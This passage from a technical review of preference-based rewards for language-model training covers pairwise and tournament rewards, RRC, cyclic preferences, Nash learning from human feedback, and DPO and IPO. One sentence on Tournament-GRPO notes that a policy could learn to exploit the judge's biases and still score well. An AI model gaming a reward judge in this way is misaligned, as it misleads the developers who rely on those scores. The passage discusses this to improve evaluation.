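Position bias affects all these methods. To counter it, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, split each group into random pairs, judge every pair in both orders, and drop the pair if the verdicts conflict. A loser gets a fixed penalty. A winner gets a fixed bonus multiplied by the ratio of the group's shortest winner's length to its own, so a 400-word winner earns half as much as a 200-word one. Dong and colleagues ranked responses with their Bradley-Terry model partly because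 a length penalty is easy to subtract from a score, but this method corrects for length without a Bradley-Terry score. Comparing each response with only one other is crude, however, since the second-best response in the group gets the full penalty if it is paired with the best.

### RRC

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, asked why generative reward models rank responses so well but help so little in training. They fitted Bradley-Terry and generative models to the same 40,500 human preferences from HelpSteer3. The generative models reasoned before judging, with the raters' written explanations as examples of reasoning. At 3 billion parameters, the generative model was much better than the Bradley-Terry model at picking the better response on two benchmarks. They then used each model to train a Llama 3.1 8B policy with GRPO. The generative model's reward was the probability that a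 response would beat the policy's most likely response. The policy scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with the generative model and 30.5% with the Bradley-Terry model.

They blame the way the comparison was turned into a reward. After the model reasons, the probability varies little, and that variation reflects the model's confidence more than the difference in quality. In a related model that reasons about one response at a time, 42.3% of the probabilities were below 10% and 46.0% were above 90%, leaving 11.7% in between.

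Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) uses only the verdicts. One version compares all the responses in a group and counts each response's wins. The other counts wins against a few "anchor" responses, which a fixed reference policy generates before training begins. Both versions can repeat each comparison and take a majority vote.

With votes, the first version can also repair cycles. Suppose that in eight votes per pair, A beats B by 7 to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The software accepts the most lopsided results first, A over B and then B over C. It rejects C over A because that would complete a cycle, so the ranking is A, B, C. This ranking overrules eight of the 24 votes. The procedure approximates the Kemeny rule, a voting method that chooses the ranking overruling the fewest votes. Across the reported tests, the repair added 0.6 to 1.9 points.

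The table shows AlpacaEval 2 scores for policies that reason before answering, with eight responses per group and eight anchors. The final evaluator was GPT-5, which was not used for the rewards.

| Source of the reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| Bradley-Terry score | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Generative model, probability after reasoning | 31.4 | 35.8 |
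| Generative model, probability without reasoning | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| Wins within the group | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| Wins within the group, eight votes and cycle repair | 37.8 | 40.0 |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 37.5 | 41.3 |

With the larger reward model, replacing the probability with wins against anchors accounts for 3.6 points of the improvement from 35.8% to 41.3%, and voting accounts for the other 1.9. The same change raised the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 41.2 to 48.6. For a different policy, Qwen2.5-7B, the AlpacaEval 2 result with the smaller reward model rose from 30.9% to 35.8%.

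More computation doesn't explain the result. Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many calls to the 3-billion-parameter model as RRC used, and it scored 32.8% with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities. Both versions still compared each response with a single reference, while RRC compared each response with seven or eight opponents. Wang and colleagues didn't test summing probabilities over several opponents, so part of the gain may come from having more opponents rather than from discarding the probabilities.

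They argue that anchors should come from a fixed policy. If the current policy wrote them, the anchors would improve as it did, and the same response would earn less later in training. But a policy that improves enough will beat all the fixed anchors every time, and it learns nothing from equal rewards. Adding anchors helped up to a point, but performance levelled off or fell slightly at 256. They present anchors as a way to save comparisons, but this holds only when there are few anchors relative to the group size. With eight responses, using eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, while comparing all pairs takes 28.

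### Tournaments

A tournament can rank a group of responses without comparing every pair. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried several tournament designs for training agents that plan trips and write research reports. Their comparisons came from a prompted judge with a rubric, but the same designs would work with a direct preference model. They used comparisons because the judge's scores for separate responses fell in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and varied about as much when the judge scored the same response again.

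The design they chose is a knockout with seeding. The judge first compares each response with the policy's most likely one to get a provisional order. The strongest response then plays the weakest, the second strongest plays the second weakest, and so on, which keeps good responses from eliminating each other early. Responses that survive longer rank higher, and average marks from earlier matches break ties. With ranks numbered from 0 for the best, a response in a group of $N$ gets the reward

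$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

In a group of eight, this takes 14 comparisons instead of 28. On travel planning, the resulting policy won 32.5% of comparisons with a baseline, almost the same as the 32.9% from comparing all pairs. A knockout with random pairings and elimination after two losses produced a policy that won 30.2%.

In the main experiment, the tournament policy had a 41.8% win rate on travel planning, while GRPO with separate marks had 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. The gap probably overstates the benefit of comparing, because the tournament judge saw the agent's reasoning and tool use as well as its answer, while the judge that gave separate marks saw only the answer. The final evaluation covered all three.

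*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompted judge to pick the winners from groups of two or four responses. Each winner earns a point and advances. The method repeats the tournament with new random groups and rescales the total points to run from 0 to 1. On a benchmark of research reports, the best tournament design scored 55.1, compared with 50.6 for win rates over all pairs and 50.7 for the best method that marks each response separately.

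That result is tentative because it is the best of ten designs, and each design was trained only once. Their scores ranged from 46.0 to 55.1, with no clear relation to the number of repeats. The same model also supplied the rewards and evaluated the policy, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model's biases would score well on the test too. Yang and colleagues report that the method also works with other judges.

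Rewarding a response for its wins within a group makes training hard to monitor. Four responses compared in pairs always share six wins, so the average reward is 1.5 whether the policy is improving, standing still or getting worse, and only an outside test can show any change. With a reward model, a developer can see the score rise, though the rise may be misleading. With fixed anchors, the share that the policy beats can also rise during training, though it can rise for bad reasons too.

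## Cyclic preferences and training without a single score

The main theoretical argument for direct preference models has three premises: preferences between responses can be cyclic, one score per response can't express a cycle, and the information the scores leave out matters for training. The second premise is a theorem. Whether the first holds depends on how raters behave, and whether the third holds depends on what the developer wants from the policy.

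### What scores leave out

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of comparisons, and raters compare all three pairs equally often. Each response wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, so all three have an average win rate of 50%. The best Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$, the same as for guessing. A model that predicted 70% for each pair would have a loss of

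$$-(0.7 \log 0.7 + 0.3 \log 0.3) = 0.611$$

A direct preference model can reach this loss with enough data, but a reward model can't.

Replacing the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model wouldn't let single scores represent a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the majority's choice in each pair gets the higher score. It proves that, if no pair is exactly tied, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves, so checking every group of three is enough to rule out cycles.

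Fang and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model has only $n-1$ free parameters for $n(n-1)/2$ pair probabilities. With three responses, it has two parameters for three probabilities, and the missing number measures the cycle. This number is the sum of the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, which must be zero under Bradley-Terry. In the example, each log-odds is 0.85 and the sum is 2.54.

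*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) uses this idea to split any set of preferences into a part that scores can express and a cyclic part. Preferences can have a cyclic part and still give a clear ranking. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 60%, the ranking is A, B, C, but the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 1.29 instead of the zero that single scores require. A direct preference model can therefore be more accurate than a Bradley-Terry reward model even when the preferences contain no cycles.

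The Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is concave in the scores, so a fitting procedure that keeps increasing it can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. Replacing the single score with a model that allows cyclic preferences means giving up this concavity. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can express such preferences. This matters little here, because a neural network's log-likelihood isn't concave in its parameters anyway.

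### How consistent people produce a cycle

Nobody has to be inconsistent for a majority to be. Suppose three voters rank the responses as follows:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each response beats one rival and loses to the other by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and Ramon Llull had noticed it in the thirteenth century.

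If every voter is consistent, the majorities in a cycle of three can't average more than two-thirds. No ranking puts A above B, B above C and C above A, so each voter agrees with at most two of the three statements, and the three percentages can't sum to more than 200%. In the 70% example they sum to 210%, so at least some raters must be inconsistent themselves, perhaps because they notice different qualities in different pairs.

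Liu and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of all mixes of the six possible rankings of three responses produce a majority cycle. In similar simulations with 10,000 voters, *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (2023) reports cycles in 24% of cases with four alternatives and 67% with six. In both sets of simulations, all alternatives start out equal, which is unrealistic when some responses are plainly bad.

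Liu and colleagues also prove that with three or more raters, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows, even if some responses are better than others. This is only limited evidence against reward models, because they draw each rater's ranking from the Plackett-Luce model, and in a large population of such raters the pair probabilities follow Bradley-Terry exactly. The cycles arise because a fixed number of raters votes on more and more responses, many of them nearly equal. So majority labels from small panels will contain cycles, but a reward model could still represent the population's preferences perfectly.

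### Cycles in human verdicts

Random error alone produces cycles in recorded verdicts. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A beats C 84% of the time. One verdict on each pair then gives a cycle 15% of the time, compared with 25% for pure guessing.

Measured human rates are well below both figures. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2021) asked crowdworkers which of two documents was more relevant to a search query. They used 12 queries with 12 documents each, collected at least three verdicts per pair and took the majority. On average, 4% of triples formed a cycle, ranging from 0% to 9% across queries. An earlier study they cite found a rate of 1% for trained judges who each compared all three documents in a triple.

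When the workers could declare a tie, 25% of triples were inconsistent, but most of these weren't cycles. For example, a majority might call A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefer A to C. This could happen if people overlook small differences that add up. Among triples without ties, only 2% were inconsistent.

These rates may not carry over to responses from a language model. The documents ranged from irrelevant to highly relevant, so many pairs were easy to judge, whereas responses from one policy tend to be close in quality. Ordinary preference datasets can't provide a better estimate if each response appears in only one comparison. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human preferences between long answers but reports cycle rates only for model judges.

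People's values differ in ways that could produce majority cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that a mixture of orderings best fit human choices about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. One ordering, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with a weight of 26%, protected doctors and executives at their expense.

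### Cycles in model verdicts

Model judges have been easier to study. Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on long answers. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested judges on answers to general instructions, taking three models at a time.

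| Source | Judge | Inconsistent triples |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar (coherence of summaries) | Four models | 0.8% to 4.1% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because Jahan and colleagues leave out some triples that can't form a cycle, such as those where one answer has already beaten both others. This exclusion raises their rates. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier.

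Even when the rate of cycles per triple is low, a set of responses can contain a cycle because it has many triples. Eight summaries make 56 triples, and Gupta and Kumar found at least one cycle in 33% to 67% of documents, depending on the judge and the criterion. A GRPO group of 16 responses has 560 triples, so at a rate of 2% it would contain about 11 cycles on average.

Much of this looks like judge error. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to that of guessing. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when all three models were similar in quality, and Xu and colleagues found that position bias contributed. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions and both orders of each pair, no cycles remained among 20 models. However, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges that reasoned before comparing two responses were more accurate but produced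 more cycles.

The best evidence that noise doesn't explain everything comes from Chawla and colleagues. They had seven open-weight models repeatedly compare every pair among 50 items, using four prompt wordings and both orders. The tasks covered jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They measured how far the preferences broke the consistency rule that Bradley-Terry scores impose on any three items. The violations were too large for any single set of scores with independent noise to explain, even with the prompt wording and order held fixed. A model can break this rule without having a cycle, but some of the cycles were clear. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

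Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent orderings and uses one of them each time it answers. A mixture of up to five orderings predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most of their tests. They acknowledge that correlated errors could produce the same pattern.

Even a systematic cycle may not reflect a preference worth keeping. City populations have one correct order, but describing the judgments of four of the seven models took more than one ordering there too. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and forty-first in the main one. A direct preference model trained on this judge's labels could learn that contradiction exactly. A single score can be useful because it can't represent the contradiction, so a Bradley-Terry model would have to average the placements into one position.

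### Removing cycles from verdicts

If cycles are mostly mistakes, a developer can try to remove them. Changing the prompt seems to help little, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports that six earlier templates brought only limited improvement. *ELSPR* identifies non-transitive verdicts in a judge's training data and removes them. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes two methods that work on the judge's output. TrustJudge combines the judge's probabilities, and LLM-RankFusion combines rankings from several models.

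Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other instead of comparing each with one baseline, then fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. The correlation between their ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Fitting the scores averages out cycles but doesn't correct individual verdicts.

Gupta and Kumar repaired the rankings directly, much as RRC does. The repaired rankings agreed with the human ranking better than win-rate rankings did for one judge, worse for another and equally well for two. With only eight systems to rank, each change was one swapped pair. The repair helped a little in RRC, perhaps because training depends on the ranking within each group rather than on an average over many prompts.

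*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model, then fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. This risks circular reasoning because a reward model's own preferences never form a cycle, so the check would also remove cycles that raters really have.

### The best policy without a score

With scores, the best policy is the one with the highest average score after the KL penalty. Without them, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose looking for a policy that no other policy beats. They set up a game in which two policies each write a response, and each tries to have its own preferred:

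$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[ P(\pi \succ \pi' \mid x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_0) \Big]$$

$P(\pi \succ \pi' \mid x)$ is the chance that a rater prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$, and both divergences are for the prompt $x$. The last term has a plus sign because the opponent is also penalized for moving away from the reference policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. The game is symmetric, so both players can use the same policy at equilibrium, and each then wins half the time. Munos and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique when $\beta > 0$.

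In the 70% cycle without the penalty, a policy that always writes A loses 70% of comparisons to one that always writes C. If the policy instead writes each response a third of the time, every response wins $(50 + 70 + 30)/3 = 50\%$ of comparisons against it, so no opponent has an advantage and the equal mixture is the equilibrium. If it wrote A 40% of the time and the others 30% each, an opponent that always wrote C would win 52%.

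Suppose the starting policy writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Because the Bradley-Terry scores are equal, training on them with a KL penalty leaves the policy unchanged, even though an opponent that always writes C beats it 58% of the time. Training directly on the pairwise preferences keeps the cycle that the scores leave out, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it moves the policy to an equilibrium of about 45% A, 18% B and 37% C. C gains because it beats A, the response that the starting policy writes most often.

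The equal scores came from comparing all pairs equally often. Munos and colleagues prove that if the pairs come from the policy itself, the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate against that policy. C then gets the highest score, and the policy shifts towards C. A reward model refitted to the new policy's responses would score B highest, and the next one A, so repeated refitting could keep the policy moving around the cycle indefinitely. The probability that C beats A doesn't depend on how often anyone compares them, so an ideal direct preference model wouldn't need refitting. But a real one is less accurate on unfamiliar responses.

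### Finding the equilibrium

In a cyclic game, a policy trained to beat its current self can circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Its average over time may converge, but a developer would have to store many versions of the language model to use that average.

Munos and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Nash-MD. At step $t$, it blends the current policy $\pi_t$ with the starting policy to make an opponent $\tilde{\pi}_t$, then favours the responses that do well against that opponent:

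$$\tilde{\pi}_t(a) \propto \pi_t(a)^{1-\eta_t\beta}\,\pi_0(a)^{\eta_t\beta} \qquad\qquad \pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \tilde{\pi}_t(a)\,\exp\!\big(\eta_t\, P(a \succ \tilde{\pi}_t)\big)$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size, $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to sum to one, and $P(a \succ \tilde{\pi}_t)$ is the average chance that $a$ beats a response from the opponent. With suitable step sizes, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. The latest policy converges, so there is no need to store earlier ones. But with $\beta = 0.1$, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 8,000 steps. The proof also assumes exact preference probabilities and a separate adjustable probability for each response. Neither assumption holds for a language model.

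In the version for language models, the policy writes one response and the opponent writes another. The reward is the probability that the policy's response is preferred, minus one half, with the usual KL penalty. The opponent chooses each token from a blend of the two models' predictions, which only approximates the blend used in the theory.

Munos and colleagues tested this on summaries, with a larger language model as the final judge. The best policy, trained against an opponent in which the starting model had a weight of one eighth, won 60% of comparisons with a policy trained on a reward model and 59% with one trained against itself. A policy trained only to beat the starting model won 15% against the reward-model policy, which suggests caution about using one fixed reference. They caution that the comparison with the reward model isn't a fair test, because the result also depends on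 the quality of the two learned models and they didn't tune the methods carefully.

Later work has sought faster or simpler methods. Munos and colleagues note that an online version of IPO, a relative of DPO, amounts to self-play in this game. They also cite a self-play method whose latest policy converges, but the speed depends on the smallest probability the starting model gives to any response, which is tiny for long texts. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies optimistic multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of winning responses using a prediction of the opponent's next change. After an initial phase, its error shrinks by a constant factor per step, and it converges to the equilibrium of the original game, without a KL penalty.

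Their guarantee requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability. The equal mixture in the 70% example meets this condition. The condition seems unrealistic over all possible texts, because every response, even gibberish, would have to win exactly half its comparisons against the equilibrium.

### Disagreement without cycles

Maximising reward can differ from maximising preference even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly. In an example from Munos and colleagues, responses A, B and C have strengths 1, 9 and 2. B beats both others, so an unconstrained policy should always write B under either objective. If the policy must write A exactly twice as often as B, a mixture of two thirds A and one third B has an average score of $\tfrac{1}{3}\log 9 = 0.73$, while C scores $\log 2 = 0.69$. Maximising reward therefore selects the mixture, but C beats that mixture in 50 of 99 comparisons.

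The margin is tiny here but can be large. With strengths of 1, a million and 50, the mixture still has the higher average score (4.61 against 3.91), but C wins 65% of comparisons against it. A few outstanding responses can outweigh many poor ones in the average score but not in the win rate, because scores have no upper limit and a response can't win more than 100% of its comparisons.

No real policy has to write one response exactly twice as often as another, but a KL penalty has a similar, softer effect because it keeps the policy near the starting model's proportions. It isn't obvious whether average reward or win rate is the better objective. Average reward makes sense if score differences measure how much users benefit, but the scores only summarise how often raters chose each response. Win rate doesn't require that assumption, but it ignores how much better the winner was.

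### Who benefits from a mixed policy

Even when a policy is a mixture, a user receives one response at a time. If the policy always writes A for the three voters above, one voter gets their first choice, one their second and one their third. Under the equal mixture, each voter has a one-third chance of getting their first, second or third choice, so the average outcome is the same. The mixture is fairer, but it may give the same person conflicting answers when they repeat a question. If the cycle came from a judge's mistakes, the mixture may also include wrong answers.

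Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects a diverse population better. They imagine three groups, each with a firm preference on a different pair of responses and none on the other two pairs, so that the combined preferences form a cycle. With groups of 32%, 34% and 34%, the equilibrium without a penalty gives the three responses probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%. Maximising a Bradley-Terry score without a penalty always produces a single response, and a different one if the first group grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each. The contrast is much weaker with a KL penalty, because the three scores are nearly equal and the policy would stay close to its starting point.

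The equilibrium protects minorities only if no response wins a majority against every other. Liu and colleagues prove that if such a response exists, the equilibrium without a penalty gives it all the probability, even if other responses form a cycle. In one of their examples, this happens to a response that beats its three rivals with only 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. They argue that such winners become rare as the number of responses grows, but this rarity again results from small panels voting on many responses. In a large population that follows their model, the response with the greatest strength beats all the others.

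A reward model can even lead to better results for the minority. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters ranked A first and 40% ranked it last, Bradley-Terry scores favoured the compromise, B. The equilibrium policy without a penalty always produces A, because A beats each rival with 60% of the vote. Adding near-copies of C wouldn't change this, which is an advantage over Bradley-Terry scores. However, 40% of users would always get the response they like least.

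## Direct preference optimisation and how it differs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on existing verdicts, whereas a direct preference model predicts verdicts. DPO also differs in using scores. It fits no separate reward model, but the policy's own probabilities contain a Bradley-Terry score for every response.

### Deriving the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises it is

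$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{b} \pi_0(b \mid x)\, e^{r(x,b)/\beta}$$

where the normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this reward into the objective for one prompt shows why $\pi^*$ is the best policy:

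$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[r(x,a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels:

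$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(b \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)}\right)$$

The last step puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and chooses its parameters by maximum likelihood. With $a_i^+$ chosen and $a_i^-$ rejected in comparison $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i^- \mid x_i)}\right)$$

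This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by $\hat{r}_\theta(x,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}$, usually called the implicit reward.

### The loss for one pair

Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that the two models give a pair of responses these log-probabilities, which are invented:

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | -40 | -35 |
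| Policy | -38 | -36 |
| Change | +2 | -1 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | -0.1 |

The gap in implicit reward is 0.3, so the policy assigns the recorded verdict a probability of $\sigma(0.3) = 57\%$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.55$. Before training, both implicit rewards were zero, so the loss was 0.69.

The next step makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, with a weight of $1 - 0.574 = 0.43$. The same factor appears in the reward model's gradient. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor, the policy could degenerate.

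The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall while both responses become less probable and the lost probability moves to responses outside the preference data. If the chosen response's log-probability had dropped to -42 and the rejected one's to -39, the gap would be 0.2 and the loss 0.60, still lower than at the start.

In the table, the policy is still about seven times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, object that DPO rewards improvement over the starting model, even if the policy remains more likely to write the worse response. Suppose raters choose the better response 70% of the time, which corresponds to a true reward gap of 0.85. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy raises the log-probability of the better response relative to the worse one by only $0.85/0.5 = 1.7$, from -5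 to -3.3, so it is still 27 times as likely to write the worse response.

Their conclusion that DPO and reinforcement learning then optimise different objectives seems too strong. As they acknowledge, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective also prefers the worse response in such cases, because the penalty is strong and the starting model is poor. Still, a developer can't infer from a falling DPO loss that the policy has come to prefer the responses raters chose.

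### The policy as a reward model

Under DPO, the policy can express any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has a policy whose implicit reward matches it up to a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect preferences between responses.

DPO shares the Bradley-Terry model's limits. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and reinforcement learning on the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores have the same best policy even when the preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided a finite best fit exists. In the 70% cycle, if every pair is compared equally often, DPO therefore leaves the policy where it started, even if the labels come from a direct preference model that represents the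 cycle perfectly.

In practice, reinforcement learning and DPO can produce different policies because neither reaches its theoretical optimum. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* points out that reinforcement learning penalises divergence from the reference model throughout training, whereas DPO's loss accounts for it only at the optimum.

### When one response always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mainly object to what happens when the verdict on a pair is unanimous. If $a$ beats $b$ every time, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, as in the three-option example. The best policy then gives $b$ zero probability, however large $\beta$ is, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model.

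Small samples of verdicts are often unanimous. If raters prefer $a$ 80% of the time, three verdicts will all favour $a$ about half the time. Most preference datasets have only one verdict per pair, so every pair is unanimous.

A separate reward model has the same optimum, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models in practice underfit such data, so the gaps stay finite and the KL penalty still works. DPO lacks this accidental protection. Stopping training early also helps DPO, but then the length of training, rather than $\beta$, controls how far the policy moves.

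Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with a win rate:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(a \succ \mu \mid x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, and $P(a \succ \mu \mid x)$ is the average chance that $a$ beats a response from it. A win rate can't exceed 1, so no verdict can outweigh the penalty without limit. For a recorded comparison, the loss becomes

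$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(a^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(a^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, whereas IPO's is lowest when the gap equals $1/(2\beta)$ and rises again beyond it. If a pair has many verdicts and a share $p$ of them favour $a$, the two losses are lowest at these gaps:

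| Share of verdicts for $a$ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $0.85/\beta$ | $0.20/\beta$ |
| 99% | $4.60/\beta$ | $0.49/\beta$ |
| 100% | infinite | $0.50/\beta$ |

Suppose the starting model writes two responses equally often and the first is always preferred. DPO's best policy always writes the first, whatever the value of $\beta$. IPO's best policy writes it with probability $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 99% for $\beta = 0.1$, 62% for $\beta = 1$ and 51% for $\beta = 10$.

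Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference by training tiny policies, not language models, to choose among three responses. When each pair had one verdict and the verdicts formed a consistent ranking, policies trained with DPO ended up always choosing the top response at every penalty strength they tried, while those trained with IPO stayed near the starting policy when the penalty was strong.

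IPO's fixed target also has a drawback. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still prefer the rejected response, if the starting model favoured it by more than $1/(2\beta)$ in log-probability. In the worked example, the starting model favours the rejected response by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is also 5, so reaching it makes the two responses equally probable. With any larger $\beta$, the rejected response remains more probable.

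*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which uses a version of IPO, says that the method can model non-transitive preferences. IPO doesn't assume Bradley-Terry, but it still reduces each response to one number, its win rate against $\mu$. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and every pair is compared equally often, all three win rates are 50% and IPO leaves the policy unchanged, as DPO does.

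### Where the labels come from

The original, offline form of DPO trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs. As the policy changes, its responses become less like the ones in those pairs. In online DPO, the current policy generates new responses, a labeller picks a winner and a loser, the policy takes a training step, and the cycle repeats.

Any of the three sources can label the preference pairs. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used a prompted judge, as did *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026). Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, scored several responses with a reward model and paired the highest with the lowest. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) takes its labels from a generative model that compares two responses. Direct preference models suit DPO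 particularly well because DPO needs only a winner and a loser, so the comparison doesn't have to be converted into a reward.

Lanchantin and colleagues also measured how much fresh responses matter. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and separately on ordinary user requests, where the reward model supplied the labels. The offline runs used responses from the starting model. The last two columns show results on user requests with GPT-4o as the evaluator:

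| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new responses from an updated policy every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

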